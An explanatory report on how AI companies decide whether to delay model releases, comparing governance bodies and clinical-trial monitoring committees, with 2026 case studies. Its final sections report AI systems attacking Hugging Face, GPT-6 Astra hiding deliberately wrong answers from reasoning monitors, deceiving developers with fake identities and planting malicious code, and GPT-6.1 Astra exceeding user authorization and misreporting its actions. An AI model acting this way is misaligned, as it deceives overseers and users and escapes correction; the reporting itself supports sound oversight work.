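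The first happened in India in late 2022, when Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated the model. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, described the episode at the Musk trial. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she didn't think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

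The second case involves GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch and had misstated the position of the company's lawyers. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo presented his account to David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, who replied that a board cannot accept such conduct. Schizer was answering a hypothetical question, not confirming the facts.

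In India, one partner went ahead without waiting for the joint review, whereas with GPT-4 Turbo, if McCauley is right, the chief executive misled colleagues about whether the rules required a review at all. The board never got to vote in either case, so nobody had to outvote it. Campbell makes a good point about precedent. Skipping the review of a fairly harmless model matters little at the time, but staff learn from it that they can launch without one.

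These events are several years old and don't show whether the joint board still reviews OpenAI's releases. The Safety and Security Committee, which was created later, has stronger formal powers, but it could be bypassed in much the same way if nobody told it about a launch.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic has an unusual governance structure, but no independent body with the specific power to stop a release. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, instead relies on an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to oversee how the company follows the policy. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, took over the role in 2024.

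The 2025 version of the policy described the decision in the most detail. Staff sent their report on a model's abilities to the chief executive and the officer, who decided whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether to release it. If they chose to go ahead, they first had to share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This rule is better than OpenAI's in one respect, because the people above management got the evidence before launch without having to ask. But the policy didn't require their approval for the release.

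Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version kept the officer and added regular public risk reports, some with outside reviewers. These reviewers can embarrass Anthropic by disagreeing with a report, but they can't delay a release. The new version also dropped the promise to pause development unilaterally if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in the company who choose their own successors and can elect a majority of its directors. If the trustees thought management was releasing dangerous models, they could appoint directors who would replace the chief executive or order management to stop. This power is potentially much greater than a veto over one model, but using it is slow and drastic, so it doesn't help much with a launch that is days away. A large enough supermajority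 of shareholders can also change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and it could order management to hold back a model. Whether it would do so depends on who the directors are, how much they know and how quickly they can meet.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

No independent body can stop a release at any of these three companies under their published safety frameworks.

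Google DeepMind comes closest to having a standing committee. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as the Responsibility and Safety Council, the AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council would review and approve the company's response when a model reached a warning level for a dangerous ability. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) Senior executives led the first two councils. These councils can presumably slow a launch by refusing to approve a plan, and their members understand the models well. But the councils are part of management, and nothing in the framework stops more senior executives from overruling them.

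Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, leaves release decisions to senior managers. Under it, Meta commits not to release a model it rates as high risk until safeguards have reduced the risk, and to stop developing a model it rates as critical risk. The same managers decide the rating, so the commitment depends on their judgment. Meta's Oversight Board, which is made up of outsiders, can issue binding rulings about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but it does not deal with model releases. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so the company's board of directors is unlikely to stop a launch he wants.

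xAI's framework of August 2025 makes individual employees, whom it calls risk owners, responsible for particular risks. This at least makes clear who should act when something goes wrong. But it sets up no committee, and a risk owner who wanted to delay a model would have to persuade the same management that wanted to launch it. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, acquired xAI in 2026. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

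An internal body can be effective because executives who see test results every day can delay a model earlier, and with less fuss, than part-time directors who are briefed near the end. Managers at several companies held back models or restricted access to them in 2026. But a company that relies on its managers has no formal check if they are wrong or if commercial pressure keeps them from delaying a release.

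The table compares the bodies by their formal powers. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI follow their 2025 frameworks.

| Body | Who appoints it | Independent of management? | What it is told before a release | Can it stop a release? | Who can overrule it | What it publishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Yes, but most members probably also sit on the company's board | A briefing on tests for major releases; no minimum notice | Yes, even if the model is within the thresholds | Not management; the full board's power is unclear | No regular account of its decisions |
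| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Management | No | Reports on abilities and safeguards | No, it recommends | The chief executive or a delegate | Nothing itself; staff can request summaries |
| Microsoft and OpenAI: Deployment Safety Board | The two companies | No | Models due for review, though at least one allegedly skipped it | It was meant to approve releases | Unclear | No regular account of its decisions |
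| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | No, they are management | Staff findings on abilities and safeguards | Yes | The board | Company risk reports and system cards |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Yes | Under the 2025 policy, the decision and the evidence for it | No, but it can elect most of the board | A large supermajority of shareholders can change its terms | No regular account of its views on releases |
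| Google DeepMind: review councils | Management | No | Plans for models that reach a warning level | Probably, by withholding approval | Senior executives | No regular account of their decisions |
| Meta: senior managers | Management | No | Risk assessments | Yes | The chief executive | Company reports only |
| xAI: risk owners | Management | No | Unclear | No formal power | Management | Company model cards only |

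## How to set up and run a committee that can delay a release

Most choices in setting up a release committee trade knowledge of the model against independence from the people who want to sell it. An engineer on the testing team knows which tests were weak, but may own shares in the company and work for the executive who set the launch date. A retired judge has neither conflict of interest but may not understand the test results. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) works through the options for AI companies. It covers ethics boards in general, including whether they should review model releases and perhaps veto or delay them.

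### Inside or outside the company

The members of an internal committee are employees, so they hear about problems early and know whom to ask. But senior managers can disband the committee at any time, and a member who opposes a launch may damage their own career. An external committee is a separate legal body under contract to the company. Schuett and colleagues think it would be more independent and more credible, partly because the contract can make its decisions binding. It could also work for several companies and learn from each. But they expect few companies to accept an external committee, and it would probably take longer to learn what was happening inside the company.

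A company can still break a binding contract and launch. The worst legal consequence is liability for the breach, so the size of the penalty matters. A company that expects to earn $100 million by launching a month early might choose to pay a $1 million penalty.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is close to an external committee because it belongs to the company's nonprofit parent. A company without such a parent could get much of the same benefit by having an external committee decide whether to delay a release and an internal group prepare the evidence.

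### Who appoints and removes the members

Google's attempt at an outside board failed over its choice of members. According to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*, the company announced an eight-member advisory council on March 26, 2019, and one person declined the invitation within a week. Thousands of employees signed a petition to remove another member, Heritage Foundation president Kay Coles James, over her comments about transgender people and her organization's skepticism about climate change. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* reports that the council lasted barely more than a week. It was due to meet four times that year.

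Schuett and colleagues suggest that a separate formation committee, with enough time and expertise, choose the committee's first members. After that, the committee should fill its own vacancies, because a company that picks every new member can gradually change the committee's direction. One drawback is that outsiders may find it hard to join. In *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials*, many of the 22 people interviewed about similar committees in medicine found recruitment somewhat exclusive. Letting outsiders propose candidates, as Meta's Oversight Board does, would help.

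Removing a member should require a supermajority and a stated reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. Members should never be removed for casting an unwelcome vote. Limiting them to a single term of four or five years would also mean they don't have to please whoever decides on reappointments.

Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at had 10 to 20 members. A release committee has to meet at short notice, so five to seven members is probably better, although one member's conflict of interest matters more on a committee that small.

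### Pay and shareholdings

Members who have to read hundreds of pages before each launch need proper pay. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, paid the members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. But if their pay comes straight from the company, management can threaten to cut it. Meta reduces this risk by funding the board's trust several years in advance.

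Shares are a bigger problem than fees. A member with $2 million in company stock would lose $60,000 if a delay cut the price by 3%. Clinical trials are traditionally stricter about financial ties. Many have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who see the results as they accumulate and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, says members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the trial's commercial sponsor, apart from their fee, or with its direct competitors. The rule about competitors makes sense for AI too, because someone who owns shares in a rival could profit from a delay.

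The FDA advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment in question. A release committee would struggle to follow this literally, since most people who know enough about AI risk have taken a public position on it. The FDA also warns that too strict a definition of independence would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers. For a release committee, it is more realistic to publish each member's views and avoid appointing five people with the same views.

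### Expertise, staff and budget

Data monitoring committees combine doctors who know the disease with at least one statistician. A second, independent statistician prepares the analyses but has no vote. An equivalent committee for AI would include people who have run model evaluations, a statistician, and specialists in security and biology. A few analysts would work only for the committee, so that it needn't rely on the company's interpretation of the results.

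Experienced members may be hard to find. DeMets (2013), in *Data monitoring committees*, described a serious shortage of trained members even after four decades of such committees, and most of the 22 interviewees had learned on the job. A new release committee should therefore practice on a past release before it decides on a new one.

Meta's Oversight Board has an annual budget of $20 million. A release committee could cost far less, perhaps about $3 million a year for five part-time members, three analysts and $1 million of outside tests. The company should also agree to cover members' legal costs if somebody sues them over a decision. In *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials*, Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found such protection in only one of 13 charters, though their sample was small and limited to charters they could get.

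### Veto or advice

Axon's ethics board influenced the company's decisions for several years. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting social media data. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a narrow trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much broader plan to station such drones in schools and other public places.

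In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's chair, Barry Friedman, said he had begged the chief executive not to go public without first consulting the board, which its operating principles required. Nine of the 12 members resigned within days. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that the company then halted the project.

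Resignations from Axon's ethics board led the company to pause its Taser drone project, which the board's vote had not done, but members can only resign once. Axon replaced the board with a council that gives feedback on a limited number of products, and later bought a maker of military drones. A duty to consult a committee is therefore weak unless ignoring the committee has consequences. At a minimum, the committee should have the right to publish its objection before the launch.

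A veto is stronger, but it gives a few unelected people power over a product that might help millions, and they can be wrong. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the company's board of directors override the committee by the same majority as the committee's vote. For example, if four of five committee members vote to delay, 80% of the directors would have to vote for release. The directors should also have to publish their reasons for overriding the committee.

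### If the committee doesn't answer

The rules must specify whether a release goes ahead or waits if the committee has said nothing by the launch date. US drug law has tried both. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, a 1938 law let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency intervened. Frances Kelsey, who joined the agency as a reviewer in 1960, recalls in a memoir on the FDA's website that reviewers got a reminder on day 59. She had heard that a drug was once approved because somebody forgot.

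Kelsey's second assignment was thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. To keep it off the market, she and her colleagues had to find specific deficiencies in the application and send the company a letter before the deadline. In 1962, Congress changed the rule so that a new drug could not be sold until the agency actively approved it.

A release should wait until the committee votes to approve it. If a release could go ahead without a vote, management would gain by sending the evidence late or scheduling the launch while members are away. Requiring a vote gives management a reason to send a complete file early. A deadline can keep a slow or understaffed committee from blocking a good product indefinitely. If the committee hasn't voted within, say, 15 working days of receiving the full file, the decision could pass to the company's full board, which would also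 have to approve the release explicitly.

The rules also need a broad definition of "release". While Kelsey held up the application, the company gave thalidomide to nearly 20,000 Americans without the FDA's knowledge, and the agency later identified 17 cases of birth defects in the country. Public previews, "experimental" versions and trials with outside users should all count as releases. Otherwise, a company could avoid the committee by calling a launch something else.

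### The evidence file and the time to read it

The review starts with a file of evidence. The file should contain the results on the model's abilities and safeguards, the full list of evaluation gaps, the external evaluators' own reports, and any written objections from staff. It should also give management's estimate of what a delay would cost, since the committee has to weigh that too.

The usual failure is a file that is accurate but hard to use. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may, intentionally or not, bury important information in long documents. One sign is a list of gaps that hardly changes from one model to the next, or that rates every gap as unimportant. The committee's analysts can check the file by tracing five randomly chosen results back to the raw records. If two don't match the summary, the committee should send the file back.

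Members then need time to read the file. A full working week is a reasonable minimum, starting when the file is complete and restarting if the developer changes the model significantly. Often the company has already announced the launch date, so any delay becomes a public embarrassment. If the marketing team booked the launch event before the committee received the file, management was probably expecting approval.

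### Private sessions and questions

Data monitoring committees hold open and closed sessions. Company representatives can attend the open session, which covers matters such as how many patients have joined. In the closed session, only the members and the statistician who prepared the analysis see how the treatments compare. A speaker at a 2001 FDA meeting described a breach of this rule in a trial of HA-1A, a sepsis treatment, in which the sponsor's vice president for research sat in on the closed session and saw the interim results.

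A release committee should meet managers first, then the external evaluators alone, and then staff who disagree with the release, also alone. Evaluators who hope for another contract, or employees who hope for a promotion, may soften their criticism if an executive is in the room. Anyone reviewing the process can check the attendance list to see whether the sessions were private.

If no dissenters come forward for one launch, perhaps everybody agrees, but if none come forward for five in a row, people may be afraid to speak. The committee can find out by picking several of the people who ran the tests and interviewing them, so that nobody has to volunteer.

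Members should put their important questions in writing and get written answers from a named person. A good question is "What result would have made you recommend a delay?", because someone who can't answer it probably hadn't decided what would justify a delay before seeing the results. Signs that this step has failed include answers such as "we are comfortable with the risk" and questions that are still unanswered when members vote.

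### The decision and the reasons for it

The committee can approve the release, approve it with conditions, or delay it. The wording of the question affects how hard members find it to decide. In *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025) read 990 explanations that members of a cancer drug panel gave for their votes. Only 9% expressed difficulty in deciding. The rate was lowest, at about 4%, when members were asked directly whether the agency should approve a drug, and roughly twice that when they were asked whether its benefits outweighed its risks. A release committee should therefore vote on a direct question such as "Should the company release this version on April 7?"

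Approval should need a majority of all members, not just those present, so that absences don't make a release easier to approve. Requiring unanimity would go too far, because one member could then block every model.

When the committee approves a release with conditions, each condition needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Otherwise, conditional approval becomes no different in practice from unconditional approval. A growing number of overdue conditions when the next model arrives is a sign of this problem. When the committee delays a release, it should name the missing test or repair and set a date for the next vote.

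The FDA recommends that a data monitoring committee send the sponsor a written report after every meeting. If it has no changes to suggest, a single sentence is enough. A release committee needs to write more than that when it approves a model, because approval is the decision that exposes the public to the risk. For Heron 2, the invented model from earlier sections, the record might read:

> On April 2 we voted four to one to approve the release with conditions. The developer may release Heron 2 on April 7 if it lets only verified researchers upload laboratory photographs, keeps the calendar off, and stops every task after eight hours. Without the first condition we would have delayed the release, because nobody has tested whether the model can diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. The developer must finish that test by May 12. If it doesn't, verified researchers lose the feature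 too. The member who voted to delay wanted a one-hour limit, because nobody has tested for loss of control on longer tasks. We had the full file for six working days. We will meet again on May 14, or within two days if somebody publishes a way around the biology filter.

If the committee's reasons would still make sense with another model's name in place of "Heron 2", they are too vague to explain its decision.

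### Publication and review after launch

The company should publish the committee's decision, vote, conditions and any dissent on launch day, with the same limited redactions as the list of gaps. The discussion can stay private. The FDA's advisory panels mostly have to meet in public, and *US FDA Advisory Panel Members' Assessment of Premarket Approval Process* raises the concern that too much openness discourages frank debate.

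Publishing the committee's decisions doesn't work if outsiders hear only about approvals. Two delays at OpenAI became public only through testimony in a lawsuit. The committee should therefore publish delays as well, if necessary some months later, and its members should be free to speak if management overrules them. But one of the charters that Eckstein and colleagues studied bars members from announcing either their recommendation or the sponsor's final decision.

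Before the launch, the committee should set a date for its first review, perhaps 30 days after release, to compare what has happened with what the file predicted. This review should come before any meeting about the next model. The committee should also decide in advance what would make it restrict or withdraw the model. Withdrawal, when patients or customers already depend on the product, is a harder decision than approval. In the cancer panel study, members expressed difficulty in about 19% of votes on whether to keep or withdraw an approved use, compared with 4% of votes on whether to approve a drug.

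### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Some trials set a numerical rule in advance for when to stop. But early results fluctuate, so the more often a committee checks them, the more likely it is to see a difference that is only chance. Suppose two treatments are equally good and the committee stops the trial as soon as a difference reaches the usual 5% significance level. If it checks the data five times, it has about a 14% chance of stopping by mistake.

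The Haybittle–Peto boundary solves this by requiring much stronger evidence at the interim looks. The committee considers stopping early only if a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance at most once in 1,000 times (p ≤ 0.001). Four interim looks then add at most 0.4 percentage points to the risk of a false alarm, so the final analysis can still use the 5% level. For example, if 20 patients in one group and 40 in an equally large group have blood clots, p is about 0.01 and the trial continues. With 20 and 50, p is below 0.001 and the committee would probably recommend stopping.

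*CRISTAL*, an Australian trial, compared aspirin with another drug for preventing blood clots after hip and knee replacements. A year into the trial, concern about one of the groups led the organizers to set up a monitoring board with a surgeon, a blood specialist and a statistician. They agreed on the 0.001 rule before looking at the results. In September 2020 the board recommended continuing the trial. In November it looked again and found that the results had crossed the boundary, and the trial stopped recruiting in December.

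Such a rule is useful mainly because nobody can change the threshold after seeing the data, but it is still only a guide. The FDA says it is usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and it leaves the final decision to the sponsor. All 13 charters in Eckstein and colleagues' sample made the committee advisory, and only two covered what to do if the committee disagreed with the sponsor or trial leaders. One provided for an outside arbitrator, and the other let the committee disband.

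### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The FDA also has advisory committees that vote on matters such as whether to approve a new drug. The votes aren't binding, but the agency usually follows them. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the agency's actions matched 262 of 298 votes (88%) at meetings from 2010 to 2021. Earlier studies found disagreement in 22% and 28% of cases.

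In the long run, the FDA has followed its advisers' positive votes on new drugs more often than their negative ones. By November 2022, it had approved 97% of the drugs that had a positive vote and turned down 67% of those with a negative one. Many of the approvals that followed a negative vote came after new evidence. One year after the vote, the figures were 85% and 88%. Among drugs that eventually won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. So a negative vote often goes with a long delay, even though the advisers have no power to impose one.

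This agreement is encouraging for committees that can only advise, but Daval and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove influence. The advisers may be predicting what the agency was going to do, or the agency may organize meetings to favor the answer it wants. The agency can also consult its advisers less often. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and the agency rarely called advisers back before approving a drug they had rejected. An AI company could do the same by classifying fewer launches as "major", so outsiders should watch how many releases go to the committee as well as how it votes.

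### Where the comparison with AI fails

An FDA panel advises a public regulator that can keep a drug off the market. A company's release committee usually has no such regulator to act on its advice, so a manager who ignores it may face bad publicity at most.

Drug trials also let a committee count outcomes among hundreds or thousands of patients, usually with a comparison group. The worst harms from an AI model, such as help with a biological attack, are too dangerous to allow even once in order to measure them, so the committee has to rely on tests that only approximate them. An AI model, unlike a drug, may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better.

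The 0.001 boundary would be a poor rule for a release. Suppose a committee will tolerate a 0.5% failure rate on some test, and the developer runs the test 500 times. It would take ten failures, an observed rate of 2%, to show at the 0.001 level that the true rate is higher. But even zero failures would not show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, because that takes about 600 runs without a failure. By these standards, any result from zero to nine failures would leave open whether the true rate is above or below 0.5%. The boundary suits a trial, where the default is to continue and the aim is to avoid stopping too hastily, but the default before a release should be to wait. The practice of setting the threshold before the test is still worth copying.

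The FDA warns that a monitoring committee may be impractical for short clinical trials, which can end before it has met. A committee overseeing AI releases could face the same problem, since major releases can be only weeks apart. For short trials, the agency suggests building in pauses, such as one before each increase in dose. An AI developer could similarly pause for a committee vote before each expansion of access, for example from 1,000 users to a million.

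### What a delay is worth

A committee can estimate the value of a delay by multiplying three guesses: the chance that the model has a serious fault, the chance of finding and fixing it during the delay, and the harm it would cause if left unfixed. Suppose the chance of a fault is 2%, the chance of finding and fixing it is 50%, and the harm would be $5 billion. The delay is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $5 billion, or $50 million. If waiting two weeks costs $28 million, the company should wait.

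The answer moves in direct proportion to each guess:

| Guess | If lower | Value of the delay | If higher | Value of the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a serious fault (2%) | 0.5% | $12.5 million | 8% | $200 million |
| Chance that the delay finds and fixes it (50%) | 25% | $25 million | 75% | $75 million |
| Harm ($5 billion) | $1.25 billion | $12.5 million | $20 billion | $200 million |
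| All three together | As above | About $1.6 million | As above | $1.2 billion |

None of these alternatives is absurd, but the highest result is more than 700 times the lowest. Members should write down their guesses before discussing them, because a single confident estimate from management can easily sway everyone.

The second guess depends on what happens during the delay. A committee is unlikely to learn much by waiting without a new test, unless somebody else is learning about the product in the meantime. Kelsey's objections to thalidomide, for example, concerned weak clinical evidence, and the birth defects came to light because the drug was on sale abroad. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, cites two drug researchers who believe that even the stricter rules of 1962 would not have kept thalidomide off the American market, since the usual animal tests and clinical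 trials of the time might have missed the problem. A committee that delays an AI model nobody else is using can't count on others to discover its problems, so it should name the test it is waiting for.

The value of a delay also falls each time one finds nothing. After one clean result, the chance of a fault drops from 2% to about 1%, so a second delay with an equally good new test would be worth about $25 million, and a third about $13 million. If each delay costs $28 million, only the first is worthwhile.

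The value of a delay also depends on whose losses are counted. If the developer would pay only a fifth of the damage, the delay is worth $10 million to the developer and $50 million to everybody together. Management could then sensibly choose to launch when the public would be better off waiting. The losses from waiting also depend on who is counted. Revenue that goes to a rival for two weeks is a loss to the company but not necessarily to society, while a patient loses something by going without a useful medical tool. The harm figure should also include only the harm that this release would add. If a rival already sells a model with the same dangerous ability, the added harm may be much less than $5 billion.

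The guesses are so poor that the range in the table runs from far below $28 million to far above it, and neither side can prove its case. The outcome therefore often depends on who has the burden of proof. The release goes ahead if the committee must show that the model is dangerous, but is delayed if the developer must show that it is safe enough.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense because wrongly approving a release costs far more than wrongly delaying one. An unnecessary delay costs $28 million. Releasing a faulty model costs $2.5 billion on average, about 90 times as much, if a delay would have had an even chance of preventing the harm. On these figures, the committee should approve a release only if it believes the chance of a serious fault is below about 1.1%. The developer is also the party that can run the missing test.

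Nobody can prove a model completely safe, so a committee that demanded such proof could delay a release forever. As a fair compromise, the developer should bear the burden of proof until it has run the test the committee named. If the test finds no problem, anyone who wants a second delay should have to identify a different gap in the testing and explain why another two weeks would probably close it.

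## Releases that were delayed and releases that went ahead

Outsiders rarely see a release committee at work. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, has testified that it formally requested two delays, but the models' names aren't public. In the cases that outsiders can follow in some detail, the decision came from company executives or a government:

| Model | Date | Delay or restriction | Who announced or ordered it |
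| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | None, after a reported week of compressed testing | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | July 2025 | Postponed indefinitely | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Approved organizations only | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's two most advanced models | June 2026 | Withdrawn for 19 days | US Commerce Department |
| GPT-5.6 | 2026 | Limited first release | OpenAI, at the government's request |
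| GPT-6 Astra | August–September 2026 | 27 days from first warning to launch | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Cancelled | OpenAI |

### Two earlier cases at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, shortly before it announced the first version of its committee. The Washington Post reported that July that staff had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said that more than 70 outside experts had taken part in red-teaming the model. Both can be true, since the number of testers doesn't show how long anyone had to act on what they found. OpenAI had a rule at the time against releasing models above "medium" risk, but the rule gave little protection if the tests were too hurried to find the risk.

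In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), the company wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and Altman pointed out that nobody can take back a model's weights after release. This is an unusually good reason to wait, because OpenAI can add a filter to a faulty model on its own servers or switch it off, but it can do neither for copies on other people's computers. The postponement may have been one of the two delays the committee requested.

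### Claude Mythos Preview and the government's intervention

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public over safety concerns and offered access only to approved organizations, according to Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026). Anthropic's policy at the time gave no independent body a veto over releases, so management presumably made this decision.

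A restricted release lets some organizations benefit while the developer learns how the model behaves in real use. But each approved organization is another place where somebody could misuse or steal access, and independent researchers who aren't on the list can't check the developer's claims. By November, Anthropic had made the restriction a regular arrangement, offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations and Fable 5.2 to everyone else.

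According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order does not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

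That description seems fair, since a company that knows the government can force a withdrawal has good reason to agree to a mere request. The June action also shows that the government can pull a model customers already depend on, a power no company committee has publicly used.

### How OpenAI delayed Astra

GPT-6 Astra was delayed mainly because of the break-in at Hugging Face that summer and Astra's own test results. OpenAI identified the models responsible for the break-in as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with refusals reduced for a test of their hacking skills. Astra was not involved in the attack.

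Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

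OpenAI issued its warning about Astra on August 7. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it based the warning on evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments, and had concluded only the night before that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. The launch date was unclear at the time, so the delay may have been shorter than the 27 days between the warning and the launch.

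OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and continued the rest. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, including use in training and testing.

The new monitoring gave ordinary staff more power to stop the model. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send this alert within 30 minutes of detection, and the teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A dangerous run might therefore continue for about an hour after detection, which is still sooner than a committee is likely to meet. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

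On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it rated Astra Critical. OpenAI said the run restarted only after new safety and security requirements were in place, so it may well have followed its framework's rule on halting development of Critical models. But in its account, OpenAI doesn't say who judged those requirements sufficient.

### The evidence for releasing Astra

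The Critical rating was based partly on tests by human experts. In those tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also found a way to get from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. In a separate automated test, the model found and used two previously unreported flaws.

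OpenAI argued that stronger safeguards made release acceptable anyway. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applied stricter refusals to accounts that looked risky. It also built a test from the hardest tasks in the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face attack, in which the models could attack nearby systems instead of solving the assigned problem. Sol tried to do this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These runs had no production safeguards, so they measured the models' own behavior.

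According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the most advanced cyber features would go only to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI acknowledged that this would also delay legitimate security work, and warned that its monitors might stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the wider release on September 3 also began with a limited set of organizations. The release came two days after the Critical rating became public, which left outsiders little time to question the rating.

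The weakest part of the case for release concerned monitoring. OpenAI relies on monitors to catch Astra if it misbehaves, and many of them read the reasoning the model writes before it acts. But OpenAI found Astra much better than Sol at controlling that reasoning. When Astra was told to give deliberately wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only its reasoning missed at least 89% of those wrong answers. The same monitor caught Sol nearly every time. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve math problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol.

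OpenAI's main defense is that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The company says Astra rarely misbehaves on its own, and a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack in one of the hacking tests. This is a reasonable defense of the model's character, but monitors exist in case that character is worse than expected. In one test, Astra also became harder to monitor when it had information about the monitor but no instruction to evade it.

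A release committee could reasonably have approved the launch or asked for more work on the monitors first. OpenAI at least disclosed the problem on launch day, in both the safety overview and the full card, but the overview omitted several other gaps in the testing.

OpenAI's own test had found no attacks by Astra, but that result didn't hold in later tests by the UK institute. On September 28, the institute reported that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive developers, posted from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. Although the model often suspected it was in a simulation, the institute's Robert Kirk, quoted in Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), said it also attacked targets it had stated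 were real.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model was meant to power ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

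The model that OpenAI held off on releasing did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorized and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two faults are worse together than either is alone, because a user who gets a false report may never learn that the model exceeded its instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

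Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. A model that stays strictly within scope may give up at the first obstacle, while a more persistent one may do things nobody asked for. This helps explain how an update meant to make the model more independent could also make it less safe.

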